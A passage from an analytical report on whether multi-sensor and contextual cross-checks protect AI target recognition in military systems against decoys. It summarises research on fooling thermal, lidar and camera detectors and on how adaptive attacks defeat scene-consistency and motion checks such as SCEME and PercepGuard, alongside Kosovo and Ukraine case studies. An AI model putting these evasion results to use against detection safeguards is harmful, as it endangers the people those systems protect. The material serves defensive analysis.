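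They also simulated the effects on two models that fuse visible and thermal images, altering only the thermal images. With the hottest source, average precision for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94, fell by 0.80 in one model and 0.31 in the other. The paper's abstract gives a smaller overall drop for the fused models, 45%. Average precision for cars fell much less, by 0.10 and 0.18. Afterimages produced a false pedestrian in up to 56% of images with one model and 70% with the other, and ghosts did so in up to 98% and 91%.

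The false pedestrians are more revealing for cross-checking, because the fused models reported a person almost every time even though the visible image showed nobody. At least one of these models gives priority to thermal features, on the assumption that the visible camera will work badly in poor light. A rule requiring a separate detection in each image would probably have rejected most of the false pedestrians, but it would also have missed real people on a dark night.

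The road tests used only thermal cameras. On a car travelling at 40 km/h, the heat source caused detectors to miss a pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from two of the cameras and in 43% to 78% from the third. In separate drives, afterimages caused false pedestrian detections at rates of at least 92%, 84% and 55% for the three cameras.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one remedy for each fault. The camera can ignore extreme hot spots when it adjusts contrast, stop correcting a pixel whose drift estimate keeps rising, and dim the places where a strong heat source would create ghosts. The first remedy reduced the loss of accuracy in detecting pedestrians from 50% to 4%, and in a test with a real pedestrian it restored detection to between 96% and 100%. The other two removed the afterimages and ghosts in tests. All three need only a change in signal processing, not another sensor. These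 results are encouraging, but most of the experiments used a small heat source within 5 metres of the camera, and the remedies have not yet been tested against an attacker who designs a source to get round them.

### From the test track to the battlefield

Only three of the experiments on deceiving two or more sensors with an object included physical tests.

| Deception | Sensors | Success in simulation | Success with real objects |
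|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cone, Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar | 100% | 90% in a miniature test |
| Boards, Zhu, Miao and colleagues | Lidar, camera and radar | 94% | 90% in two road scenes |
| Clothing, Zhu and colleagues | Visible and thermal | 99.6% | 71.0% in varied settings |

The loss was largest where the physical conditions varied most. The boards had to work in two scenes that the attackers chose, and the miniature cone stood in the part of the model road where the detectors found a normal cone most easily. The clothing had to work indoors and outdoors, at different times of day and from every side. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three experiments, but 71% is probably a better guide than 90% to what an attacker who doesn't control the setting could expect.

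The physical tests in the table took place at no more than about 30 metres, and the drive towards a heat lamp at 40 km/h began about 50 metres away. Van Lier and colleagues filmed their military vehicles from a kilometre or more. At that range, a whole vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels and fine details of a pattern would disappear, which should weaken some deceptions. But the detector also has less evidence at that distance, and the boards worked better at 30 metres than at 5.

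The targets were people, cars and small roadside objects. A tank has a hot engine and is larger, so there is more surface to disguise. Cao and colleagues avoided full-sized cars because they are much harder to print and deploy. Heat sources also had less effect on cars than on pedestrians, which suggests that results for pedestrians may overstate the risk for vehicles. Armies have more money and time than university laboratories, though, so size may be less of an obstacle for them.

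In most of the experiments, the attackers also knew the detector in detail. That assumption is reasonable for an enemy who has recovered a weapon intact, but less reasonable in the first weeks after a new system arrives.

An attack's success in single images can also be misleading. In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that a system that tracks people over time may recover someone it lost in one frame. They recommend testing attacks over time, across several cameras and distances, and on visible and thermal sensors together. The detectors still found people in the special clothing in about 29% of images, which might be enough to track them. But tracking can also help the attacker. Zhu, Miao and colleagues note that driving software often ignores an object until it has been detected several times, so the software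 may discard a few scattered detections as false alarms.

The most important limit is that all three physical experiments in the table tested whether sensors would miss something real, and none measured how often one object could make several sensors report the same false vehicle. The usual argument for cross-checking is that it stops a weapon from attacking something false. Hiding a real vehicle is probably easier than imitating one. To hide a car, the attacker only has to push each detector's score below its threshold, whatever the detector takes the car for instead, while an object that imitates a tank has to push every score above the threshold for the same label and in the same place. In simulation, the rooftop object hid vehicles in 43% of cases but created false ones in only 12%, and even a random object created false ones in 4%.

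## Surrounding objects and terrain as evidence

The ground under an object, the objects around it and what has happened there over the past few days are also evidence of whether it is a decoy. Copying a tank's outline and heat does not reproduce any of these, even if the copy deceives every sensor. How much this evidence helps against deliberate deception depends on who controls the surroundings and on whether the system measures them separately from the object.

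### How context changes a probability

Some objects, such as tanks and fuel trucks, usually occur together. Nearby objects also indicate scale, so a "tank" half as long as the car beside it is probably a model. A map can show slope, water and ground type. Video shows how an object moves, and earlier images show whether it has moved.

Suppose a drone's software has found 200 objects with a tank's outline. Of these, 100 are tanks and 100 are lookalikes, such as tractors and wrecks, so judging by outline alone, each object has a 50% chance of being a tank. The table uses invented figures to show how one fact about the surroundings changes that probability.

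| Surroundings | Tanks found there | Lookalikes found there | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near other military vehicles | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |
| Among farm machinery | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 5% |
| On ground a tank can cross | 99% | 70% | 1.4 | 59% |
| On ground a tank cannot cross | 1% | 30% | 0.03 | 3% |

Impassable ground almost rules out a tank, but passable ground is so common that it hardly raises the probability of one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for military neighbours and passable ground would also be wrong, because military vehicles are usually on ground they can cross.

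These figures assume that every lookalike is there by chance. If 50 of the 100 lookalikes are instead decoys, and decoys are near military vehicles as often as real tanks are, then the objects near military vehicles are 60 tanks, 30 decoys and 3 other lookalikes. The probability that one of these objects is a tank falls from 91% to 65%.

### Checking whether a scene makes sense

Most detectors use context without anyone designing them to, because the later layers of the network draw on a large part of the image. An explicit check goes further by learning what normally accompanies each kind of object and raising an alarm when a detection does not fit. For example, if an altered stop sign makes a detector report a speed limit sign, the zebra crossing next to it is a reason for suspicion.

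Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check called SCEME. It describes each region of an image by its appearance and by how the neighbouring regions, the background and the whole scene influence its classification. For each class of object, such as "aeroplane", a small network learns to compress and reconstruct the descriptions of genuine examples. If an attack makes the detector label a dog as an aeroplane, the aeroplane network reconstructs the dog's description badly, and the large error triggers an alarm.

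The researchers tested SCEME on two public photograph collections, PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object, and MS COCO, with 80. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the check rates an altered region as more suspicious than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against digital attacks, SCEME scored 0.94 on PASCAL VOC and 0.96 on MS COCO for false labels, 0.98 on both for hidden objects, and 0.87 and 0.89 for false objects. Its scores were lowest for false objects, which are the kind of error that decoys cause.

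Explicit context contributed less to these scores than one might expect. A version of SCEME that used only the appearance of each region, which already includes some context, scored 0.87 and 0.90 for false labels. A simple check of which objects occur together scored only 0.68 and 0.61. But explicit context helped considerably when false alarms had to be rare. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, the full check caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the appearance-only version caught 33%. At a rate of 10%, they caught 93% and 91%. The results at 0.1% are probably more useful, because the rate applies to each region and an image may contain hundreds of regions.

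SCEME works with only one type of detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a later check, developed by members of the same group, that needs only a detector's output. The check turns the detected objects and their rough positions into a sentence in an artificial language. A language model then hides one object at a time and estimates how well that object fits the others. The worst fit becomes the scene's score.

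This check scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for false labels and false objects, across both collections and two detectors. For hidden objects it scored 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and only 0.55 on MS COCO. Photographs in MS COCO contain nearly eight objects on average, and a scene usually still makes sense with one removed. A weapon that relied on such a check would therefore be poor at detecting that an object had been hidden.

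The check also cannot detect a false label that fits the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these errors tend to do less harm, because a self-driving car should avoid both. That argument doesn't apply to weapons, because a civilian lorry and a military one are equally plausible on a road, and confusing them could kill the civilian driver.

### Checking how an object moves

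Movement can provide evidence that a single image lacks. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a 2023 defence for self-driving cars. A tracker draws a box around an object in each video frame, and a network guesses the object's class from the sequence of boxes alone. If the detector reports a person but the boxes change shape and position as a car's would, the system raises an alarm.

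In tests on recorded driving scenes, an attacker put a patch of noise on the back of a car to make the detector report a person. The PercepGuard defense caught more than 99% of these attacks when the attacker did not try to evade it, with false alarms in at most 5% of cases. It caught 86% when the attacker adapted to it and used the largest patch, but only 42% when the attacker could alter everything in view except the sky.

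The researchers then added the test car's speed and its speed relative to the object, both measured by other sensors. They tested this version in a driving simulator against an adaptive attacker who used the largest patch.

| Sensors the attacker controlled | Attacks that PercepGuard caught |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| All three | 73% |

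The speed sensor helped because it is inside the car, where a patch on another vehicle cannot affect it. Once the attacker controlled every sensor, the extra measurements no longer helped. The detection rate was then lower than the 86% for boxes alone, although the 86% comes from a different data set. On real roads, with patches displayed by a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

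Later tests of PercepGuard were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a competing defence, ran PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and reports an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. The paper acknowledges that the sequences were difficult to construct, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the boxes slightly without changing the label, and PercepGuard detected it in 4 of 400 scenes.

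*FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on camera systems that follow a moving target, designed to keep the false track consistent over time. PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 2.8%, below its false alarm rate of roughly 5%, so an alarm would not have been evidence of an attack. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports that a static disguise can also produce a smooth but false track by exploiting the change in viewing angle as a car approaches. The researchers expect consistency checks to reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

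Other movement checks may be harder to evade. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that an adaptive attacker needs disturbances 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on object tracking. In *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), a check that compared detected cars with their predicted positions found 91% of the false cars an attacker had inserted into lidar data.

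Unlike those false cars, which existed only in the data, a decoy is a solid object whose position stays consistent from one frame to the next. It also may not need to move, since a parked dummy has the same track as a parked tank. Even on the road, a tank and a tractor probably move more alike than a car and a pedestrian do. Movement is therefore likely to be more useful for detecting a false label on a moving vehicle than for detecting a stationary decoy.

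### When attackers plan for the check

The group that developed SCEME also showed how to defeat it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) designed attacks that fool the detector while keeping the contextual description of the scene close to normal. They set the check so that it wrongly rejected 10% of unaltered images. The table combines their results into the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check.

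| Attacker's aim | PASCAL VOC, ignoring the check | PASCAL VOC, planning for it | MS COCO, ignoring the check | MS COCO, planning for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| Hidden object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| False object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

In one case, the attack made the detector report a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. The false table made the television more consistent with its surroundings.

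Keeping the details of the check secret gave hardly any protection. The researchers trained their own copy of the system on different photographs from the same kind of source and designed the attacks against that copy. Of the attacks that fooled the original detector, 87% to 96% also passed the original check, about the same share as when the researchers had full knowledge of the system.

An attacker can also relabel surrounding objects to match a false label. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) tests a check that passes a scene only if every pair of detected objects has appeared together in the training photographs. If an attacker relabels a pedestrian crossing as a boat in a scene with a stop sign, the scene fails, because boats and stop signs rarely occur together. If the attacker also relabels the stop sign as water, the scene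 passes.

The researchers tested this on 500 photographs with two to six objects each, allowing the attacker a single attempt and no feedback. With large changes to the image and full knowledge of the detector, consistent labels raised the success rate from 34% to 93%. On three detectors that the attack was not designed for, success rose from 25–30% to 51–62%. With much smaller changes, it rose from 14–18% to only 23–28%.

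Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these results favour the attacker in one important respect, because the attacker and the defender used the same record of which objects occur together. They rarely do in practice, though their records may differ little for everyday scenes. An earlier paper from the group, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), compared the co-occurrence patterns in PASCAL VOC and MS COCO and found an average correlation of 0.90. Military scenes are less well documented in public, but an army knows how its own vehicles are usually arranged.

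The earlier paper also tested detectors without an explicit check. With medium-sized changes to PASCAL VOC photographs, altering the surrounding objects to suit the false label raised the attack's average success rate on six unfamiliar detectors from 29% to 46%. This suggests that ordinary detectors rely on context too. But giving the surrounding objects random labels raised the rate to 40%, so consistency accounted for only about a third of the gain. Some of the rest may have come from repeated attempts, since the attacker could keep adding objects one at a time until the attack worked.

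All of these attacks on scene checks were digital, and most altered the whole image. When Yin and colleagues changed only the target's region of the image, the success rate for creating a false object on PASCAL VOC fell from 66% to 33%. Attacks also tended to succeed less often in scenes with more objects. Context checks can therefore make an attack considerably harder if the attacker controls only one object in a crowded scene.

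### Evidence from the same image

The results for single objects are less reassuring when the indicators share a camera and a network, because one disturbance can then alter them together. Even an object's appearance and its surroundings are only partly separate indicators, because the network's description of the object already includes information from elsewhere in the picture.

Context can even help an attacker who never touches the target. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) created patterns that kept a widely used detector from finding a chosen kind of object, without overlapping any such object in the image. Training the detector to rely less on its surroundings made it more robust. *CBA* (2023) extends this to aerial images, where patterns in the background hid aircraft from detectors in physical tests.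 When a detector of this kind uses more context, an attacker can interfere with it from a larger area.

A physical decoy creates a different problem because its surroundings may all be real. The digital attackers had to change the labels of neighbouring objects to make a false label plausible, but someone who puts out a decoy can choose where it goes, as armies do in war. If the decoy is near real military vehicles on suitable ground, every contextual indicator is correct and a consistency check will detect no mismatch. The surroundings show that the location suits a tank, but they would show the same if the location were empty.

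Terrain can be nearly impossible to fake and still provide little protection, because an opponent can place a decoy in an existing field. A terrain check removes many natural false alarms and perhaps some careless decoys. Against a careful opponent, it mainly limits where decoys can go.

A stored map has one advantage over context from a camera, because nothing in front of the camera can change it. But the weapon has to know its own position to look up the right part of the map, and satellite navigation signals can be jammed or spoofed. The map also has to be current, since rain can make a field impassable for a tank in a day and engineers can bridge a river.

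### What is harder to stage

Most experiments on scene checks used single photographs, so we can learn little from them about evidence that builds up over days. A defender of contextual evidence could argue that a real unit leaves tracks, receives supplies, and moves and repairs its vehicles. Imitating all that takes people, fuel and time for as long as the other side might be watching. The observer may also have images from before the deception began, which the deceiver can't change.

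The earlier example shows how much such a record might help. In it, 60 tanks, 30 decoys and 3 other lookalikes were near the military vehicles. Suppose that over several days a drone sees signs of activity at 80% of the tanks and the other lookalikes, but at only 20% of the decoys. The objects with signs of activity are then 48 tanks, 6 decoys and about 2 other lookalikes, so the probability that one of them is a tank rises from 65% to 85%. If the opponent stages activity at 80% of the decoys as well, the probability falls back to 65%.

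So the argument depends on how much that staging costs, which is plausibly much more than the decoy. PercepGuard's results with an untouched speed sensor also support the argument, since evidence the attacker cannot tamper with is worth more than another reading from the same camera. But the argument has three weaknesses.

- **Activity is often evidence about a place.** Supply trucks and fresh tracks show that a unit is nearby. Unless the drone has followed a particular vehicle, they may not show which of ten objects is real, and a decoy beside a working unit benefits from genuine activity.
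- **The record may be incomplete.** A drone that passes over twice a day will miss most movements, and a weapon that arrives without earlier images cannot use any of this.
- **Real tanks may fail.** In the example, the check excludes 12 of the 60 tanks because they did nothing noticeable. A crew that expects to be watched has good reason to keep still.

None of the experiments described so far tested a combined check of heat, surroundings and terrain against an attacker who knew about all three. The tests of scene consistency used ordinary photographs, the movement checks used mostly driving scenes, and the tests of disguises in visible light and heat did not check the surroundings. The hypothesis that a full set of contextual indicators would defeat an informed opponent is therefore reasonable but has no direct support.

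### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Relying on context also causes errors without any deception. A model trained on photographs in which boats are nearly always on water may partly learn to recognise water. It then misses a boat on a trailer, or reports one on an empty lake.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, have this problem too. In *SpurLens* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised objects in MS COCO photographs 88.0% of the time when the usual cues were present and 67.6% when they were absent. The cues also made models report objects that were not there. The vision component showed the same bias on its own, so the fault did not arise only from combining images with language.

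*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 vision-language models and two detectors that accept free-text descriptions of what to look for. Performance dropped significantly both when objects appeared in unexpected scenes and when scenes lacked an object one would expect. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) edited photographs to include objects that suited the scene to varying degrees, and also found that this fit affected how several models named the object.

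GPT-4o-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, so its exact figures are out of date, but the weakness appears to persist. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) describes models that may follow the background when the evidence for the object is absent, ambiguous or contradictory. It also criticises common tests for reporting only overall scores, which do not show whether a correct answer came from the object or its surroundings.

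This matters for proposals to use such models as a cross-check. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes cases where a language model detected a false label on the road. In one, the model had seven frames of data, and a stop sign became a speed limit sign in the fourth. Such a sudden change is a strong clue, but a decoy already in place when the recording began would not produce one. A model strongly biased toward typical scenes might be especially likely to misclassify a well-placed decoy as real.

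For civilians, the greater danger is that context will make them look like targets. Suppose the outline of a tractor gives a 30% probability that it is a tank. Passing a military convoy then multiplies the odds by ten, as in the first example, which raises the probability to 81%, enough to cross a threshold of 80%. Farmers, ambulance crews and people fleeing the fighting often have to use the same roads as soldiers.

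The factor of ten may also be wrong for that road. That factor is based on 60% of tanks but only 6% of lookalikes being near military vehicles. In a village where an army has moved in, the figure for lookalikes might also be 60%. Being near military vehicles would then be no evidence that an object is a tank, but a system trained elsewhere would still multiply the odds by ten. Accuracy averaged over a whole country could hide this error, because the mistakes would be concentrated in the places where soldiers and civilians live closest together.

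Designers could reduce the danger by letting context lower the probability that an object is a target but never raise it. The tractor would then stay at 30% beside the convoy, and an object among farm machinery would still be judged less likely to be a target. However, the system would miss more real tanks, both those it could identify only with the help of their surroundings and those that are somewhere unusual.

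## What a complete deception costs: field trials and wartime decoys

A cross-check can be useful even if an opponent can defeat it, as long as defeating it costs the opponent more than the deception gains. This is probably the strongest practical case for requiring several indicators to agree. Field trials show how well deceptions work outside the laboratory, and wars show what armies spend on decoys and what they gain from them.

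### The RAND scenario

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues gives the most detailed version of the cost argument. In its scenario, the United States is looking for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. These produce far too much data for people to examine, so software searches each channel, a fusion system combines the detections, and a person reviews whatever it flags. The enemy can either hide the asset or use decoys to swamp the reviewers with false alarms.

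The researchers studied only hiding, so their results cover false negatives but not the false positives that decoys cause. They left decoys for later work, citing limited time, limited resources and their sponsor's preference.

The researchers first tested how much it helps to keep a model secret. A small network that recognised objects in a public collection of tiny photographs was right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew everything about it cut that to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data (a black-box attack) cut it to 18%. Either drop would be enough to disrupt an operation. The researchers also tried keeping spare models in reserve, each trained on a third of the data, in case an enemy stole the first. The spares did worse under the black-box attack, at 10% to 12% accuracy, because each had learned from fewer examples.

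### A Jeep in the desert

Next, the researchers took printed patterns outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They then ran three detectors on the video, and had full knowledge of how all three worked. In digital tests, the patterns had cut detection rates almost to zero. In the field, the effect depended strongly on altitude and disappeared above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

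Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against aircraft watching from much farther away. A pattern that large would be practical only for something that rarely moves, and the enemy could not choose the aircraft's viewing angle. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that other teams had reported their best examples.

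None of the detectors in the trial had a category for Jeeps, two had no training on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the detectors could locate the vehicle rather than identify it. The altitude limit is more reassuring for surveillance aircraft than for a small attack drone, which has to cover the last 30 metres to reach its target, although it may already have locked on by then.

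### Radar and intercepted speech

For radar, the researchers trained a detector on images of ten types of military vehicle inserted into larger radar scenes. Its mean average precision was 57%, but fell to 32% when they added the simulated echoes of small reflectors to the vehicles. Retraining the detector on such images raised the score to 56%.

So the defender could undo this attack with a software update. The reflectors would also have made the area more conspicuous, perhaps prompting someone to send a camera or inspect the image themselves. This supports cross-checking, since an attempt to hide from one sensor can prompt a check with another. But the test was a simulation, and the researchers did not try larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a scene completely. They also note that transmitters can send a radar false echoes that deceive both software and human analysts.

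The test of intercepted communications used software that identifies speakers by voice. The software was right 82% of the time on recordings in Mandarin. A well-known adversarial attack lowered this to 70%. Two cruder methods, which required no knowledge of the software, did more damage. Adding static lowered accuracy to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Over a real radio link, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy for software to transcribe.

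Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that fusing channels reduces the risk further. In their summary, they recommend fusion as a way to make attacks much more expensive for the enemy.

Their evidence on fusion is much weaker than their evidence on single channels. They tested the three channels separately, on unrelated data, and never tried to deceive a fused system. They reason that a printed pattern over a target would not fool a radar or a listening post, and they cite an interview with an expert at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their statement that attacks were limited to one type of sensor was out of date when the study appeared in December 2022, because Cao and colleagues had shown an attack on both cameras and lidar the year before.

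The finding that ordinary methods can be cheaper and more effective makes exotic patterns less worrying but conventional decoys more so, because a decoy is an ordinary method. Its builder copies the target and does not need to know anything about the software.

### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Serbian forces there hid their vehicles and put out decoys, and people still disagree about what NATO hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the rival counts.

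| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap is a matter of definition. NATO counted vehicles its aircraft had hit. A survey team found wrecks on the ground for only 26 of the 93 tanks and guns in that count. Newsweek took its figures from a draft by that team.

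NATO cross-checked pilots' reports of hits, accepting a report if at least one other source supported it. In a letter printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Newsweek replied that 55% of the accepted strikes had only one supporting source. In just over four in ten of those, which would be more than a fifth of all accepted strikes, that source was a flash detected by a satellite. A bomb makes much the same flash whether it hits a tank, a dummy or an empty field, so the flash is evidence that the pilot dropped a bomb but almost no evidence of what it hit.

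A RAND history, *Disjointed War*, found the damage uncertain but probably modest. NATO's assessors said the Serbs had quickly removed damaged vehicles, but the survey team found no drag marks. *Disjointed War* also says the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters, though *True Blue* says it used about a hundred. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it. That loss of nine is smaller than the 13 its own general had admitted, so the declarations may not be reliable either.

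Fisk (1999) reports in *Liberation Of Kosovo* that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. *Disjointed War*, however, states that nobody counted the departing equipment.

*True Blue* reports that only 25 of the 1,102 strikes NATO accepted, or about 2%, had hit decoys. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the Air Force on the analysis of the campaign. The Independent gave NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns: 93 confirmed hits, 19 duplicate reports, 9 decoys and 60 that investigators could not confirm.

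Without the duplicates, 162 strikes remain. Decoys drew between 6% of them, if none of the unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, and 43%, if all of them did. NATO's figures therefore don't support the popular story that its pilots mostly bombed dummies, but they don't rule out that decoys drew many more strikes than the official count.

### Why pilots bombed suspected decoys

A strike on a decoy doesn't prove that the decoy deceived anyone. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls flying 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. Air defences kept the pilots above 10,000 feet, where decoys were hard to tell from real vehicles, so they often made little effort to distinguish the two and struck whatever they found. If the target vanished when hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this practice, arguing that targets were scarce and bombs were plentiful.

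One of Haun's own strikes shows a different problem. On 12 May 1999 he found a long metal barn in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. The day before, a drone had detected Serbian forces moving vehicles into another large building. Earthworks near the barn looked like those the Serbs dug for their tanks, and heavy-vehicle tracks led from them to the barn. Haun and two Turkish F-16s bombed it, and it burned with the same odd yellowish-green smoke as the building from the day before.

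In 2010 Haun visited the farm. The owner's family confirmed that Serbian tanks had used the barn but said the troops had left the day before the attack. The family had then moved in a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. Two people were in the adjoining house when the first bomb fell, and both survived. Haun writes of the evidence for the strike that "none of these indications was wrong".

Nobody had tried to deceive Haun. The indicators failed together because they were all evidence of where tanks had been, and the tanks had moved. Haun visited six strike sites, and witnesses confirmed the reports wherever Haun had seen the target directly. The barn was the only target Haun had inferred from indirect signs. Haun calls this evidence anecdotal and biased, but it is a real case in which contextual indicators agreed and led to the wrong conclusion.

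### Ukraine up to December 2026

The recent record is larger, but much of it comes from people with a commercial or military interest in the subject. Maurin, who served at a command post near Pokrovsk, has since founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. Maurin discloses this and is careful about what the evidence supports.

The best-documented decoys in Maurin's account are aerial. Since 2024, Russia has mixed its armed Shahed and Geran attack drones with two unarmed types, Gerbera and Parodiya, whose radar return is similar enough for defenders to treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys, and puts the price of each decoy below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, and with its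 own long-range decoy, Spectr, which is meant to exhaust Russian air defences.

In January 2025, Ukrainian commanders did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk, so Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. Their reaction revealed that the Russians held the position. The deception required only a radio and equipment the unit already had, but it fooled people rather than an autonomous system.

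Mannequins are among the simplest decoys. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November that Russia had put them in trenches. The article's summary describes only a risk that AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier. It also attributes those systems to Russia, although the headline is about Ukrainian drones, so it is poor evidence about any particular recogniser.

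These reports show that armies use decoys and that decoys can make an opponent react, but not that a decoy has deceived an automated recogniser in combat. Even a missile fired at a decoy drone is weak evidence of deception, since the crew may have suspected a decoy and fired anyway. Demonstrating deception would take the weapon's record of the label and score it gave the object, and proof of what the object was. Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting process is automated.

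### When it pays to shoot at everything

Suppose a defender thinks that an approaching drone is armed with probability p. Firing at it is worthwhile if

p × damage prevented > cost of the shot

If half the drones are decoys, a $1 million missile is worth firing only if an armed drone would do more than $2 million of damage. A $2,500 interceptor is worth firing if the damage would exceed $5,000. With a weapon that cheap, the defender can shoot at nearly everything and has little reason to care which drones are armed. The defender can also fire up to four interceptors at a $10,000 decoy without spending more than the decoy cost, though this ignores the cost of radars and crews.

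The same is true of Haun's reasoning about plentiful bombs. It may be acceptable when a bomb that misses a real target can only hit an empty dummy, but it fails when the bomb might hit a barn with a family next to it. A weapon that attacks ground targets near civilians therefore needs some way to tell the two apart, even if its ammunition costs almost nothing.

The value of such a check depends partly on how many decoys there are. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, analyses a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a company mixes fake passwords with real ones and learns of an intrusion when someone uses a fake. Gans proves that an intruder who is only just willing to try a password has the most to gain from checking it first.

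Suppose destroying a real tank is worth 10 units and wasting a missile on a decoy costs 1. If half the apparent tanks are real, firing without a check is clearly worthwhile, and a perfect check saves an average of 0.5 units per object. If only one in 11 is real, firing without a check just breaks even, and a perfect check is worth about 0.9 units per object. A check that costs 0.6 units per object is therefore worth buying only in the second case. An army that adds decoys until its enemy is barely willing to shoot also gives that enemy the strongest reason to buy better sensors.

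Gans also finds that, at intermediate checking costs, the option to check may force the side with the decoys to use a smaller proportion of them, even if the other side never checks. A cross-check could therefore help without ever catching a decoy. However, the model assumes that the check is informative, and checking the indicators has no value if a decoy matches all of them as well as a tank does.

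### The price of a complete decoy

The prices from Ukraine are for drones that mainly have to imitate a radar return. A dummy tank that also had to match the right outline and heat, with convincing activity around it, would presumably cost more. It could still be worth the price if it protected something valuable enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an army has a $4 million vehicle with a 50% chance of being destroyed, and that decoys would reduce this to 40%. The decoys would save the army $400,000 on average, so it can justify spending up to that much on them. That would buy 40 simple decoys at $10,000 each, but only eight if a cross-check forces the army to build better ones at $50,000 each.

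The cost argument is correct that a fivefold reduction in decoys would help the other side considerably. In the earlier example with 100 tanks among 10,000 objects, an object that passed all three checks had an 11% chance of being a tank when decoys made up 10% of the non-targets. If decoys make up only 2%, the chance rises to 37%. But nearly two in three objects that passed would still be false, so a weapon that attacked all of them would mostly hit decoys. The example also assumes a fixed budget, and an army losing tanks might spend more.

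### How long a decoy keeps working

The cost of each decoy also depends on how many are used before the enemy learns to recognise them. Maurin suggests that a decoy may exploit "a window of first exposure", but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Suppose a decoy takes $200,000 to develop and $5,000 a copy to build. Each one costs $7,000 if the army uses 100 before the enemy retrains its software, but $25,000 if it uses only ten. If the only aim is to waste $20,000 attack drones, the decoy pays for itself in the first case but not in the second.

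Fast retraining can therefore do more for the defender than a slightly better sensor. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side had to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a replacement. They estimate that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice a deception is "highly variable" and depends on luck and how often people check the results.

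Decoys have a disadvantage compared with concealment, because a weapon that strikes a decoy may leave wreckage that someone can photograph, whereas a successfully hidden tank leaves nothing to investigate. Zhang and colleagues note that decoys could give the defender examples for immediate retraining, though there are two difficulties with this.

Reliable labels are hard to get. In Kosovo, about 200 people spent weeks working out what NATO had hit, using satellite images and cockpit video, and failed to confirm about half of the pilots' reports. An attack drone that destroys itself may send back even less evidence. If analysts wrongly record decoys as tanks, retraining on those labels will make the software worse.

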